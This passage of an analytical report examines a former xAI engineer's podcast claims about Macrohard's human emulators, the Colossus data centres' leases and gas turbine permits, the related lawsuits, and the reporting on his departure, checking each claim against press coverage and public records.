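The explanation fits other cases badly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* that Toby Pohlen, a co-founder, left only weeks after Musk put him in charge of Macrohard. Musk had chosen Pohlen for the new structure, so Musk is unlikely to have thought him suited only to the old one. Departures also continued. Wayt later counted, in *The SpaceXAI Exodus*, more than 50 Grok researchers and engineers who had left since the merger, some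 of whom the company had dismissed.

On 12 March, about a month after telling staff that nobody could match their pace, Musk posted that xAI "was not built right first time around". Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) connects the post with another round of resignations. Musk compared the rebuilding to what Tesla had gone through. The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again* counted the post as at least the second time he had said that xAI needed rebuilding.

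Musk didn't say what had been wrong. He could have meant the software, the hiring, the choice of products or how the teams fitted together, and only some of these would contradict Ghori. He also had a motive for being hard on the old xAI, because he was recruiting for a new one and preparing to sell shares in SpaceX. Even so, the admission damages Ghori's account of a system that worked. If Musk fixed the most urgent problem every day and looked for bottlenecks years ahead, he should have noticed faulty foundations before the company was three years old.

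## The plan to automate office work, and what became of it

Ghori's last project at xAI was Macrohard, which Musk named as a jab at Microsoft. Ghori described its human emulators as the digital counterpart of Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is developing for physical work.

### How a human emulator works

Suppose a company wants an emulator to enter a supplier's invoice into its accounting program. The emulator receives a picture of the screen a clerk would see and finds the invoice, the empty boxes and the buttons. It chooses the next small action, such as clicking the box for the amount, and sends the click to the computer as if it had come from a mouse. It then reads the updated screen and repeats the process until the invoice is in the system.

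Companies more often automate such work through an API, but many older programs don't have one, and where one exists, somebody has to write the connection and keep it working. An emulator avoids that work by using the program's screens, but designers make those for people. A program that submits a wrong amount through an API gets back an error code, whereas an emulator has to detect a line of small red text.

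### Why xAI wanted small, fast models

Rude Vulture's *xAI Ran Secret Tests Where AI Pretended to Be Human Employees* quotes Ghori most fully on Macrohard. He said xAI had decided early on "a model that would be at least 1.5 times faster than a human", and that the latest versions looked much faster, "8x maybe, maybe more". The second figure was his loose estimate of how fast the system was becoming, though liamzebedee recorded it as the target.

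Other companies were building larger models that reason for a long time before they act. Ghori thought customers would refuse to wait ten minutes for a computer to do something they could do themselves in five. If the invoice takes 60 actions, for example, a model that thinks for ten seconds before each one would need ten minutes, while a clerk who spends five seconds on each would need five. An emulator working at eight times the clerk's speed would finish in 37.5 seconds, or about 0.6 seconds per action. Ghori said he would happily pay "whatever amount of money" to have the job done in ten seconds, but that would require thirty times the clerk's speed.

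A fast model can't speed up the customer's software. If the accounting program spends one minute of the clerk's five-minute job loading pages, the emulator can only speed up the other four. At eight times human speed, those four minutes shrink to 30 seconds, so the whole job takes 90 seconds and the emulator is a little over three times as fast as the clerk.

Small models also tend to make more mistakes, and the chance of an error grows with the number of actions. A model that gets each action right 99 per cent of the time has only a 55 per cent chance of completing 60 actions without an error. At 99.9 per cent, the chance rises to 94 per cent. An emulator that finishes in 37.5 seconds has more than four minutes left to check its work before the clerk would have finished, but the extra time helps only if it can recognise its mistakes.

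### The colleague with no desk

xAI apparently didn't announce to its staff that it was testing virtual employees on them. The colleagues who messaged Ghori about an absent one on the organisation chart asked, "Is he not in today or something?" In other cases, someone asked a virtual employee for help with a piece of work, and it agreed and told the person to come to its desk. The colleague went there and found nothing.

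Rude Vulture read too much into the stories of emulators briefly fooling real workers when it concluded that xAI had a proof of concept for automating office work on a wide scale. People normally assume that a name on an organisation chart belongs to a person, so fooling them during a short exchange of messages takes very little skill.

The invitation to the desk was a failure. The emulator had no desk and wrote what a helpful office worker would usually write. The newsletter FutureParty called this a hallucination, the usual term for a false statement that an AI model produces as fluently as a true one. This one was harmless, but a system that invents a desk might also invent an invoice number. Ghori's account would be more useful if he had said whether the colleague eventually got the help, how many virtual employees there were, what jobs they had and how often a person had to correct them.

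### The steps people forget to mention

xAI was also building emulators for selected business customers. According to FutureParty, this involved watching the employees who already did the jobs. When an emulator kept failing in the same situation, Ghori's team went back to footage of people doing the task and found "like 20 different steps that are missing". The employees then said that of course they did those things and had forgotten to mention them.

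A clerk might explain that she types in the invoice amount and clicks "save". Footage might show that she also checks whether the same invoice arrived last month, converts foreign currencies and phones the purchasing department when there is no order number. She leaves these out because, after years in the job, she no longer thinks of them as separate steps.

This admission is one of the more believable parts of the interview. It also complicates Ghori's claim that going from 1,000 emulators to a million was "actually not very big" a difference. He was talking about infrastructure, and copying a finished emulator does mostly require more computers. But a million emulators would have to do many different jobs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that xAI could use 100 emulators for each job it studied. It would need to study 10,000 jobs, which would take about 400 years of engineers' time if each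 job took one engineer two weeks. The project's growth would then depend on how quickly xAI could learn new jobs, however many computers it had.

Ghori said that on the day of the recording, his team had shown Musk "a few cases" of tasks on which it had never trained the system, and that the system had done them perfectly, far better than the team had expected. The engineers knew the model well, so their surprise is some evidence that the result was impressive. But a team preparing a demonstration for Musk has good reason to choose its best examples, and Ghori didn't say how many other untrained tasks it had tried.

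If emulators could handle unfamiliar tasks reliably, xAI would need much less training for each new customer. It would still have to find the forgotten steps, because many of them are specific to one office. However capable a model is, it can't guess that invoices from one supplier must go to a certain manager first. A new employee wouldn't know that either, but would probably ask someone.

### A million emulators in parked Teslas

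xAI hoped to run a million emulators at once, and Ghori assumed that each would need its own computer. "There's like 4 million Tesla cars in North America alone," he said, and he thought they sat idle for 70 to 80 per cent of the time. xAI could "potentially pay owners to lease time off their car" and run an emulator on the computer that Tesla installed for automated driving. The cars already have power, cooling and a network connection, so xAI would not have to build anything to house the emulators. In January, as Rude Vulture noted, xAI had not confirmed the proposal.

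By Ghori's figures, an average of 2.8 to 3.2 million of the cars are idle at any given time. Running a million emulators, one per car, would therefore take about 31 to 36 per cent of the idle cars.

This calculation treats every idle car as suitable, but some have older computers that may be too weak to run an emulator, and others are parked in underground garages with a poor connection. The second and third rows of the table use invented figures for both problems to show how quickly the share rises.

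| Cars that xAI could use | Idle at an average moment | Share needed for one million emulators |
|---|---|---|
| All 4 million | 2.8 to 3.2 million | 31 to 36% |
| Half, because the rest have older computers | 1.4 to 1.6 million | 63 to 71% |
| Four fifths of that half, because the rest have poor connections | 1.12 to 1.28 million | 78 to 89% |

The owners would then have to agree. In the last case, if a quarter of them did, xAI would have room for only about 300,000 emulators. Owners might reasonably worry about wear on a computer they also rely on for driving. If a car was parked but not plugged in, the emulator would run off its battery. Ghori said the idle cars were "probably charging", but a car that is idle for 17 hours a day doesn't usually need to charge that whole time.

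An average also doesn't show when the cars are busiest. Many are on the road at the start and end of the working day, when office staff may be handing work over. If an owner drove off halfway through a task, the system would have to save the work and move it to another machine.

Security might be the hardest problem. An emulator that does a company's payroll needs a login to the payroll system and reads everybody's salary off the screen. xAI would have to persuade the company that it was safe to run the emulator on a computer in a stranger's garage, where the owner has physical access to the hardware. Encryption would help, but a customer could avoid that risk by insisting on an ordinary data centre.

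Ghori's speed estimate makes the plan look easier in one respect. If an emulator worked eight times as fast as a person, it would do eight people's work while running. xAI would then need only 125,000 emulators, or about 4 per cent of the idle cars, to match a million office workers during working hours. So it may not have needed a million computers for a very large business.

He also argued that Tesla's computers were more "capital efficient" than buying Nvidia hardware or renting from cloud companies. Leasing does save capital, since xAI would pay nothing upfront for the machines, but it might not be cheap. Musk later put the price of AI4, the chip in Tesla's recent cars, at $650. A million would cost $650 million, about 5 per cent of what the AI segment spent on buildings and equipment in 2025. If xAI paid a million owners $50 a month each, it would spend $600 million a year, almost the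 price of the chips. The stronger argument for the cars is that they already have electricity, which can take years to arrange for a new data centre.

### A price list that may not be xAI's

Some of the most striking claims about human emulators came from the website humanemulator.co, not from Ghori or any confirmed xAI source. Myers repeated several of them, and also misreported the twenty coding agents as twenty emulators. The site offers emulators at 50 cents an hour to replace workers paid $50 an hour, a saving of 99 per cent, and promises tax preparation and audits with "perfect accuracy".

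Myers called the site "xAI-sponsored" but gave no evidence that xAI owned or paid for it. Anybody can register a web address that uses a phrase from a popular podcast, so the site's prices and promises should not be attributed to xAI unless someone confirms who owns it. The promise of perfect accuracy is also hard to reconcile with an engineer's story about twenty missing steps.

### From core division to reported pause

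Less than a month after the interview, Macrohard seemed to be gaining importance. When Musk reorganised xAI on 11 February 2026, he made Macrohard one of four core areas, alongside Grok's chat and voice products, coding, and the image and video generator Imagine. Bloomberg described Macrohard as an AI software company run by digital agents, a broader project than a system for entering invoices.

Toby Pohlen, the co-founder in charge of the project, soon left. On 16 March Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that xAI had reportedly put Macrohard on "pause" in the preceding days, and blamed the loss of talent for stalling the company's biggest AI bet.

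Yet on 11 March, in roughly the same week as the reported pause, Musk presented Macrohard on X as a joint project of xAI and Tesla, also called Digital Optimus. Fortune (2026) reports that Tesla invested $2 billion in xAI in January and signed a framework agreement to work with it. Electrek's *Musk confirms xAI-Tesla joint ‘Digital Optimus’ project* (2026) reports that the project was part of that agreement.

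Musk divided the work between two AI systems. One, built by Tesla, would process the last five seconds of screen video together with the keyboard and mouse actions, and react quickly. The other, Grok, would do the slower reasoning and act as a "navigator", a role that Firstpost's *Musk unveils joint Tesla-xAI project 'Macrohard', eyes software disruption* (2026) also reported. Musk compared the two systems to the fast, instinctive and slow, deliberate kinds of thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described in people. In the invoice example, Tesla's system would click the boxes and Grok would keep track of what the clerk was trying to achieve.

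Ghori had presented small, fast models as an alternative to large ones that reason at length, whereas Musk now wanted to combine the two. The combination makes sense, because the fast system can handle routine clicks and leave difficult decisions to Grok. It also weakens the idea of running emulators entirely on parked cars. Tesla's part would run on the AI4 chip, but Musk paired it with xAI's Nvidia hardware in the cloud, so an emulator in a car would still depend on a data centre and a good connection.

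The announcement was also awkward for Musk. In September 2024 he had written that Tesla had no need to license anything from xAI. Tesla shareholders were suing him over the founding of xAI, alleging that he had diverted engineers and Nvidia chips to it from Tesla. Electrek, which is very critical of Musk on this subject, argued that a joint product helped the shareholders' case by showing that the two companies' work overlapped.

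It is hard to say how the pause and the announcement fit together. xAI may have stopped work on its own version while it moved to the joint design. Or the team may have lost too many people to continue, in which case Musk was announcing a plan that few engineers were working on. The approaching SpaceX share sale gave him good reason to sound confident. He also claimed that no other company could yet do what the system did.

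*Tesla & xAI's Digital Optimus*, a blog post by the vendor Basenor, gave a launch date of about six months after the March announcement, or around September 2026, on all Teslas with the AI4 computer. It relied on a post by an account that covers Tesla news, so the date is weak evidence of what either company had promised. There is no sign that the launch took place.

### What SpaceX told investors

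SpaceX gave a more sober account in the prospectus it filed in May, since companies can be sued over what they tell investors in such documents. Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done* (2026) quotes the main passages. SpaceX said it was developing Macrohard "together with Tesla" and expected it to "fundamentally transform how companies are structured and operate". But in the section on conflicts of interest, it said the project was in the "very early stages". The two companies had not agreed on the financial terms, who would own the intellectual property or how long they would work together.

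The prospectus makes Ghori's remarks about scale look premature. In January he expected the rollout to go "slowly at first and then very quickly", but four months later the partners had not agreed on who would pay for what. The prospectus doesn't contradict his stories about virtual employees, because lawyers write such warnings as cautiously as they can, and a project can have working prototypes before anyone agrees who owns them.

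SpaceX also wrote that Macrohard would run on state-of-the-art processors and on "next-generation Tesla processors". If the latter are AI5 chips, the successor to AI4, parked cars will not supply them. *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Musk said in November that AI5 would go to the Optimus robot and that cars would stay on AI4. Tesla says an AI5 chip has about ten times the computing power of an AI4 chip. An emulator designed for AI5 might therefore be much too demanding for a car, although xAI could still make a smaller one for AI4.

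### Grok Bot

On 11 August 2026 xAI, by then using the name SpaceXAI, released Grok Bot, which does much of what Ghori had described. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) presents it as a team of AI agents with their own cloud computer. The agents sign in to the customer's programs and work across them, including ones with "no clean API". The company had built it as an internal prototype, and its teams were using it for sales, marketing, office operations and fixing bugs.

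The company has not publicly tied Grok Bot to Macrohard, so calling it the same project under a new name would be a guess. *马斯克押注AI代理赛道，SpaceX AI推出Grok Bot，对标Anthropic与OpenAI*, a report by 龙 on a Chinese financial news site, says the company developed the product with Cursor and describes the launch as part of an effort to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. SpaceXAI's finance team had the bots pull receipts from Gmail and file expense reports, and its operations team used them to review invoices. Musk said he would widen the test once his engineers had fixed its basic problems.

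Grok Bot also has a sensible way to learn the steps that people forget to mention. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克押注智能体再出招* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, the company says the best way to teach a bot is to let it follow along while the user does the task. The bot watches each step and remembers how the user likes to work. A clerk who would forget to mention that she checks for duplicate invoices will probably still check for them while the bot is watching. But the bot will miss a step she takes only once a year, such as closing the accounts in December, unless she teaches it then.

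Speed matters less for the product than it did in Ghori's plan. He wanted emulators to be several times faster than people because he pictured a customer waiting for the result. SpaceXAI advertises that its bots keep working after the user walks away and come back only when they need approval. Someone who hands over a pile of receipts in the evening doesn't much care whether each one takes ten seconds or ten minutes, so a slower but more accurate model may be better.

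By late 2026, agents from several companies could operate ordinary programs through the screen and complete long office tasks. The best often finished software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Agents still made mistakes, which is one reason to have a person approve important actions.

Ghori was therefore right that AI would soon do office work through the same screens as people, though xAI was not alone in pursuing this. But as of early December 2026, neither SpaceX nor Tesla appears to have released a product called Macrohard or paid any car owner to run an emulator. The May prospectus remains their fullest official account of the project's progress.

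## His claims about the Memphis data centre, checked against public records

Ghori told Morse that xAI had saved time on its data centres by taking a "technically temporary" lease on the land, which he called "the fastest way to get the permitting through". He assumed the arrangement would eventually become permanent, but said it was still very short-term "for all the data centers".

Morse asked how xAI had obtained such leases. Ghori said it had worked with the local and state governments to get permits that let a company "modify this ground temporarily", typically for things like carnivals. That led to their joke that xAI was a carnival company. eWeek left out Morse's laugh and wrote that Ghori "agreed", under a heading about xAI's "carnival" strategy.

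### How a lease became a loophole

The claim grew more serious as news sites repeated it. In Briefly's extracts from Business Insider, the lease became "temporary licenses" intended for carnivals. eWeek called it a "legal loophole", and IBTimes UK wrote of "questionable authorisations". *Engineer at Elon Musk’s xAI Departs After Spilling the Beans* suggested that xAI had been "skirting regulations and getting dubious permits". In the passages these outlets quote, Ghori said that governments had agreed to what xAI was doing, not that it had broken or evaded a rule.

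The outlets' references to permits did come from Ghori, however. He talked about a lease first and permits in his next answer, although leases and permits come from different people and allow different things.

A company that leases an empty factory to fill with computers will probably need a building or land-use permit if it also pours a concrete pad outside. The local government issues these permits after checking that the work is safe and that zoning rules allow it. If the company then parks gas turbines on the pad, it may need an air permit as well. The federal Clean Air Act requires major sources of pollution to have such a permit before anyone builds or operates them, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*.

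A short lease therefore doesn't explain why permits would come faster. Many American zoning codes have a simpler procedure for temporary uses of land, which covers carnivals and often construction yards. One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that xAI used such a procedure for some of its outdoor work and that Ghori, who joined after xAI had built Colossus, confused it with the lease.

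### What the property records show

Ghori was right that xAI was leasing its original data centre, Colossus 1. CoStar's *Home to One of the World’s Largest Supercomputers* reports that Phoenix Investors, a property company, bought the former Electrolux appliance factory in late 2023 and had leased it to xAI by March 2024. The length of the lease is unclear. Because the landlord was a private company, xAI did not need a government to grant the lease, though it may have needed permits for the work.

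xAI also seems to have followed at least part of the normal process for the building. Teslarati reports that CTC Property, an xAI affiliate, had filed for a certificate of occupancy there. Local governments issue these certificates to confirm that people may use a building for its intended purpose.

Ghori's guess about the future was good. On 23 May 2026, four months after the interview, Phoenix Investors (2026) announced that its affiliate had sold the building and 217 acres to a SpaceX subsidiary for $185 million.

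But he was apparently wrong about "all the data centers". In early 2025, a company affiliated with xAI paid almost $80 million for several parcels on Tulane Road in Memphis, now the site of Colossus 2, according to property records cited by WREG, a local television station. *xAI buys Southaven property* (DeSoto County News, 2025) reported that another affiliate, MZX Tech, bought 114 acres across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, in July. The Southaven site holds the power plant for Colossus 2. The affiliates could have leased the land to xAI for short periods, but a lease between companies under the same control would not obviously speed up a permit.

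xAI did negotiate with a public landlord over another piece of land. The Economic Development Growth Engine for Memphis and Shelby County, a local development agency, owned 552 acres near Colossus 1. Teslarati reported that the proposed lease was for 21 years, at $1.65 million a year, and Memphis Business Journal's *Elon Musk’s xAI seeks 550+ acres of land in Memphis* adds that it included an option to buy. Surrett, in *XAI approved to lease 552 acres in Southwest Memphis for expansion*, reported the approval. Here xAI really was working with local government on a lease, but 21 years is not "very short-term".

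| Site | xAI's position in January 2026 | Does it fit a short-term lease? |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Tenant of Phoenix Investors | Possibly; the length is unclear |
| Colossus 2, Tulane Road | An affiliate had bought the site | No |
| Southaven power plant | An affiliate had bought the site | No |
| 552 acres near Colossus 1 | Approval for a lease, proposed at 21 years | No |

These records neither confirm nor refute the carnival part of his claim. They cover who owned or rented the land, but a permit to alter the ground temporarily would be in city or county files. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Expansion follows December announcement of supercomputer growth and tech partnership ecosystem* praises xAI's investment, but that isn't evidence about permits.

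### What the 122 days count

The 122-day figure comes from Musk, who announced that Colossus, with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, "was done in 122 days" from "start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). xAI brought it online over the Labor Day weekend of 2024. Counting back 122 days from Labor Day, 2 September, gives 3 May.

The 122 days must therefore have started more than a month after xAI had its lease, and they exclude the time spent finding a site and negotiating for it. xAI also did not have to construct a building, since the factory already had 785,000 square feet of space. CoStar News (2026) dates xAI's occupation of the property to June 2024, so some of the 122 days may have been spent on planning and orders. The empty factory probably saved much more time than the carnival loophole, which eWeek credited for the speed.

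The site was also less finished than it sounds, because it did not yet have enough power from the grid. An H100 draws at least 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before counting cooling and other equipment. At launch the site could draw only 7 megawatts from the grid, enough for about 4 per cent of the chips, according to *Elon Musk’s Nvidia-powered Colossus supercomputer faces pollution allegations from under‐reported power generators* (Tom's Hardware, 2025). Four months later, Fortune (2025) reported that the facility was still not fully online. The local utility had scheduled construction of a substation, at xAI's expense, to supply the first 150 megawatts.

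The 122 days are best understood as the time xAI took to turn an existing factory into a working data centre that ran mostly on temporary power. That is still very fast. But the 100,000 chips were not necessarily all running at full power on the last day, and the figure doesn't apply to Colossus 2.

### Eighty generators and a lot of batteries

eWeek also reported that xAI used roughly 80 mobile generators and massive battery packs to balance the load, so that training would not crash the local grid. It didn't quote Ghori's exact words on this.

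His claim about batteries is easy to believe. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all calculate at the same time and then wait for data from each other, so their power demand rises and falls very quickly. If 100,000 chips at 700 watts each dropped to half power for a second, demand would fall by 35 megawatts and then jump back. A battery can absorb the surplus and return it almost at once, which a generator can't do. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, confirms that Colossus used Tesla's Megapack batteries for this problem. Engineers elsewhere had given idle chips dummy calculations to keep demand steady, which at the largest sites could waste tens of millions of dollars of electricity a year.

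The number of generators is harder to confirm. Tom's Hardware counted 14 when Colossus was starting up in 2024. Campaigners later alleged that Memphis had at least 35 turbines and that xAI had installed 27 in Southaven by the end of 2025. Even if all of these ran at once, the total would be only 62. The Southaven turbines averaged about 18 megawatts each, and 80 machines of that size could produce nearly 1,470 megawatts, about three times the capacity alleged for the Southaven plant at the time. If Ghori's number was right, he was probably including many smaller generators.

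### The turbines in Memphis

"Temporary" status mattered much more for the turbines than for the land. xAI brought in the turbines because the utilities could not deliver enough electricity in time. *Musk Mucking Up Memphis*, an article from a University of North Carolina law journal, explains that a county policy let portable generators run without air permits if they stayed in one place for less than a year. Ghori may have had this exemption partly in mind when he talked about temporary permits, although no published quotation links his remark to turbines.

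By spring 2025, xAI had applied to the local authorities to run 15 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that opposes the plants, arranged flights to photograph the site, and residents said it had more than 30 turbines. The group later put the number at 35 or more, more than twice as many as xAI had applied to run. The county granted xAI's air permit that July. gentic.news, a small technology site, says the turbine permits expire in 2027, by which time xAI expects to rely on two substations, a solar farm and 168 Megapacks.

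The permit allowed xAI to run turbines from then on, but it didn't settle whether the company should have had one earlier. The law centre says xAI needed permits before it installed the turbines.

### The power plant across the border

xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 at a former Duke Energy plant in Southaven, Mississippi, and planned to send the power across the state border to Memphis. As SemiAnalysis pointed out, the Greater Memphis Chamber was therefore accurate when it said in May 2025 that there would be no turbines in Memphis. SemiAnalysis called this a "genius move" because opposition in Memphis had been growing.

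In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines would not need permits. The regulator considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). According to the lawsuit that followed, xAI installed 27 of them between August and December, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts.

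The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took a stricter view. In January 2026, the month of Ghori's interview, it revised its standard for new turbines to require permits for large ones even when they ran temporarily, according to gentic.news. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, says a drone from the news organisation Floodlight filmed unpermitted turbines running in Southaven nearly two weeks later.

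Several articles about Ghori went further and reported that the EPA had declared xAI's turbines illegal, which overstates what is known of the agency's action. The EPA set a general standard for a type of equipment. That standard strongly supports xAI's critics, but it is not a finding that xAI broke the law.

The plant kept growing. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, reported in July that it had 59 gas turbines, according to emails from regulators. Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, counts 69 by that month, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, and compares this to the power needs of a city more than 60 times the size of Southaven.

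### The people next door and the case for the plant

Gaffney interviewed Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the plant with her husband and children. The turbines make a constant drone, like a plane that never leaves, and her children say it keeps them awake. Her husband earns $21 an hour and their mortgage is about $500 a month, so she doesn't think they could afford to move. xAI built a $7 million sound wall, which Gaffney says does little to help.

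The health complaint is about the turbines' emissions. Earthjustice says the original 27 turbines could release more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which help form smog, along with 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. These figures are estimates of potential emissions, not measurements of the local air. The nearest homes are half a mile away, and an elementary school is a mile away.

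Tom's Hardware's later *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports allegations of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde. The increase is roughly what one would expect from the larger plant, since 69 turbines are about two and a half times as many as 27.

xAI's supporters point to investment and to the need for speed. The Chamber's president, Ted Townsend, said the expansion showed that Memphis was an ideal place for companies "leading the future of technology", and the Chamber also cited xAI's $80 million water recycling plant. The federal government's argument is about defence. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told the court under oath that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. According to DiGangi (2026), in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas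 turbine lawsuit*, the department also disclosed that the military had used Grok to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war.

That argument explains why the government wants Colossus 2 to keep running, but not why the plant couldn't have had permits and better pollution controls. xAI's strongest point is that it asked the state regulator and followed the answer. A company that installs turbines after its regulator says it needs no permit is less blameworthy than one that hides them.

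### The lawsuits

The civil rights organisation NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and MZX Tech in April 2026. They want the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, order pollution controls and impose penalties. According to Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*, they later asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues, because xAI had added more turbines.

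In June the Justice Department asked the court to let it join the case on xAI's side and to dismiss the case. Judge Debra Brown ruled on 19 October that the department could join but could not end the suit on its own authority, according to *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (Stan and The Dispute Index, 2026). The department then filed its own claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it does have this power. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reported the claim on 24 October.

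xAI's own request to dismiss the case failed on 30 October. Its lawyers had argued that the turbines were exempt because they were mobile, that the NAACP had no right to sue, and that it was unconstitutional for private groups to enforce the Clean Air Act in this way. Brown rejected all of these arguments. She accepted that the state regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but she was not bound by it, and she found that the plant was not a mobile source under the rules Mississippi had adopted.

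The ruling removed xAI's main excuse for having no permits, but Brown had not yet decided whether the company violated the Act. Bot Mutiny, which tracks the litigation, had found no schedule for the next stage as of 1 November (*xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). It also reports that xAI has told a federal appeals court that the military relies on Grok for targeting, in an attempt to pause the case.

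People who live near the plant have filed a separate proposed class action over its noise. They allege that the plant has reduced the value of their homes and their quality of life, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. xAI and SpaceX asked the court to dismiss several of the claims, which they said rested on "flawed legal theories", according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*. Neither case concerns the land lease that Ghori described.

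The penalties in the NAACP case could be large, but they may not be large enough to make a company wait for permits. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the original 27 turbines as one violation, xAI would owe up to $3.4 million a day. Gaffney cites an estimate by the energy-data firm Cleanview that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. On that estimate, 495 megawatts would bring in at least $13.6 million a day, about four times that $3.4 million. xAI was earning much less. Its revenue and X's together came to about $8.8 million a day in 2025, and much of it didn't depend on Southaven. But a company that expected to reach Cleanview's figures would have a strong financial reason to start the turbines first and argue about the permits later.

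## The departure and whether the interview caused it

Ghori's full announcement on X on 19 January read: "I have left xAI. Nothing but love to my former team and coworkers!" Tech Politics reported that he also changed his profile to "MACROHARD @xAI prev". He did not say what he would do next. The post and the profile are the only direct evidence about his exit, and neither gives a reason. "I have left" could mean that he resigned, was dismissed or agreed with a manager that he should go.

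The warm tone is weaker evidence of a friendly parting than it seems. Devin Kim, who says that xAI fired him, wrote on X in October 2025, "September was my last month at xAI!" and reminisced about his first day there. *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* (Bellan, 2026) quotes the post in its coverage of Kim's lawsuit. When co-founder Jimmy Ba left in February 2026, amid reported tensions over the quality of xAI's models, he said he wanted "to recalibrate my gradient on the big picture", according to The Decoder (2026). Engineers have practical reasons to be gracious in public, since they may own shares in the company and will want references from people who work there.

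Ghori thanked his team and coworkers but not Musk or xAI. Two sentences are too little evidence that he meant the omission as a snub.

Nobody involved gave Business Insider a comment. According to Briefly's extracts, Business Insider wrote that it was "not clear" whether Ghori's departure was related to the podcast. Ghori, xAI, Musk and Morse do not appear to have explained the departure publicly since.

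xAI's silence is not very informative, because the company often ignores such questions. It did not immediately answer Fortune (2026) about the February departures, or Reuters about Kim's lawsuit. Nor would a dismissal necessarily have left a public record. California, where Ghori was based, generally allows employers to dismiss people without giving a reason, and a company doesn't have to announce that it has let one engineer go.

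### How "left" became "fired"

Most reporters avoided saying whether Ghori resigned or was fired. In The Information, Wayt and Holmes wrote only that he "left the company shortly after" the interview was published. Business Insider wrote in its headline that he "is out", which could mean either.

Gizmodo's *Engineer at Elon Musk’s xAI Departs After Spilling the Beans* was more suggestive, putting "left" in quotation marks and mentioning speculation that xAI had fired Ghori for being too open. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua then relied on Gizmodo for an article whose English headline stated the firing as fact, *Elon Musk's xAI engineer fired after podcast appearance*. Its first paragraph still says that he left and that the firing is speculation.

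| Outlet | Date in 2026 | Wording | Evidence for a link with the interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Insider, in Briefly's extracts | Late January | "is out" | The timing, and speculation by MrBeast and others |
| Tech Politics | 20 January | "departs", "has left" | The timing, the changed profile and posts on X |
| Gizmodo | 20 to 22 January | "departs", and "left" in quotation marks | Speculation by unnamed people |
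| eWeek | 22 January | "had left" | The timing |
| dev.ua | 22 January | "fired" in the headline, "left" in the text | Gizmodo's article, and comments under the video |
| IBTimes UK | Week of 19 January | The podcast "cost" him "his job" in the headline, "departure" in the text | What "many believe" |
| The Information | Early 2026 | "left" | None; it did not suggest a cause |
| The Times of India, as listed by lzwjava | Early 2026 | "fired", in quotation marks | None in the headline |

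None of these outlets cites a document, a named witness or an anonymous insider for the claim that xAI dismissed him. The Times of India headline comes from a list that a language model compiled, so its exact wording is uncertain.

The articles are also not fully independent of each other. The IBTimes UK article is probably a rewrite of Gizmodo's. It gives largely the same quotations in the same order, and both articles joke that Musk might put a machine in charge of the company, an AI agent in Gizmodo and a robot in IBTimes UK. If it is a rewrite, Gizmodo, dev.ua and IBTimes UK amount to one report of a rumour, and Gizmodo did not say where the rumour came from.

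Business Insider counted MrBeast, the YouTube entertainer, among the "big names" who suspected a connection. His fame spread the theory, but he had no known source inside xAI. Like the less famous people who suspected the same thing, he was working from the dates of the interview and the departure. One viral post, quoted by Tech Politics, summarized the story as the job, the podcast, an "absolutely unhinged amount of leaks", and then "fired". According to dev.ua, a commenter under the video joked that this was the first and last interview with anyone from xAI.

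Hindsight probably affected the coverage too. The episode had more than 70,000 views on YouTube by 20 January, but the press reports date from after the farewell post. Reporters therefore knew Ghori had left when they searched the recording for remarks that could have got him into trouble. If he had stayed, the same remarks might have been taken as enthusiastic recruiting, and some people on X did call the interview "marketing gold".

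### Why he might have left

The San Francisco podcast Members of Technical Staff released an emergency episode titled *xAI Engineer Fired for Podcasting?* Its host, Jayden, asked whether xAI had fired Ghori or he had staged "some sort of grand exit". Jayden suggested that xAI might have fired him for revealing secrets or for not getting approval from the communications staff, but wrote, "I have no idea." Jayden did not mention that Ghori might have left for a reason unconnected with the interview.

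xAI may have dismissed Ghori for disclosing things a company might want to keep private. He described the Macrohard tests that went wrong, the unconfirmed idea of renting computers in parked Teslas, and the permits that led to the carnival joke. The Tesla idea may have been the most sensitive, because Tesla's shareholders were already suing Musk over xAI. Tech Politics also records worries that his details about generators and batteries could help competitors or people who wanted to attack the data centre.

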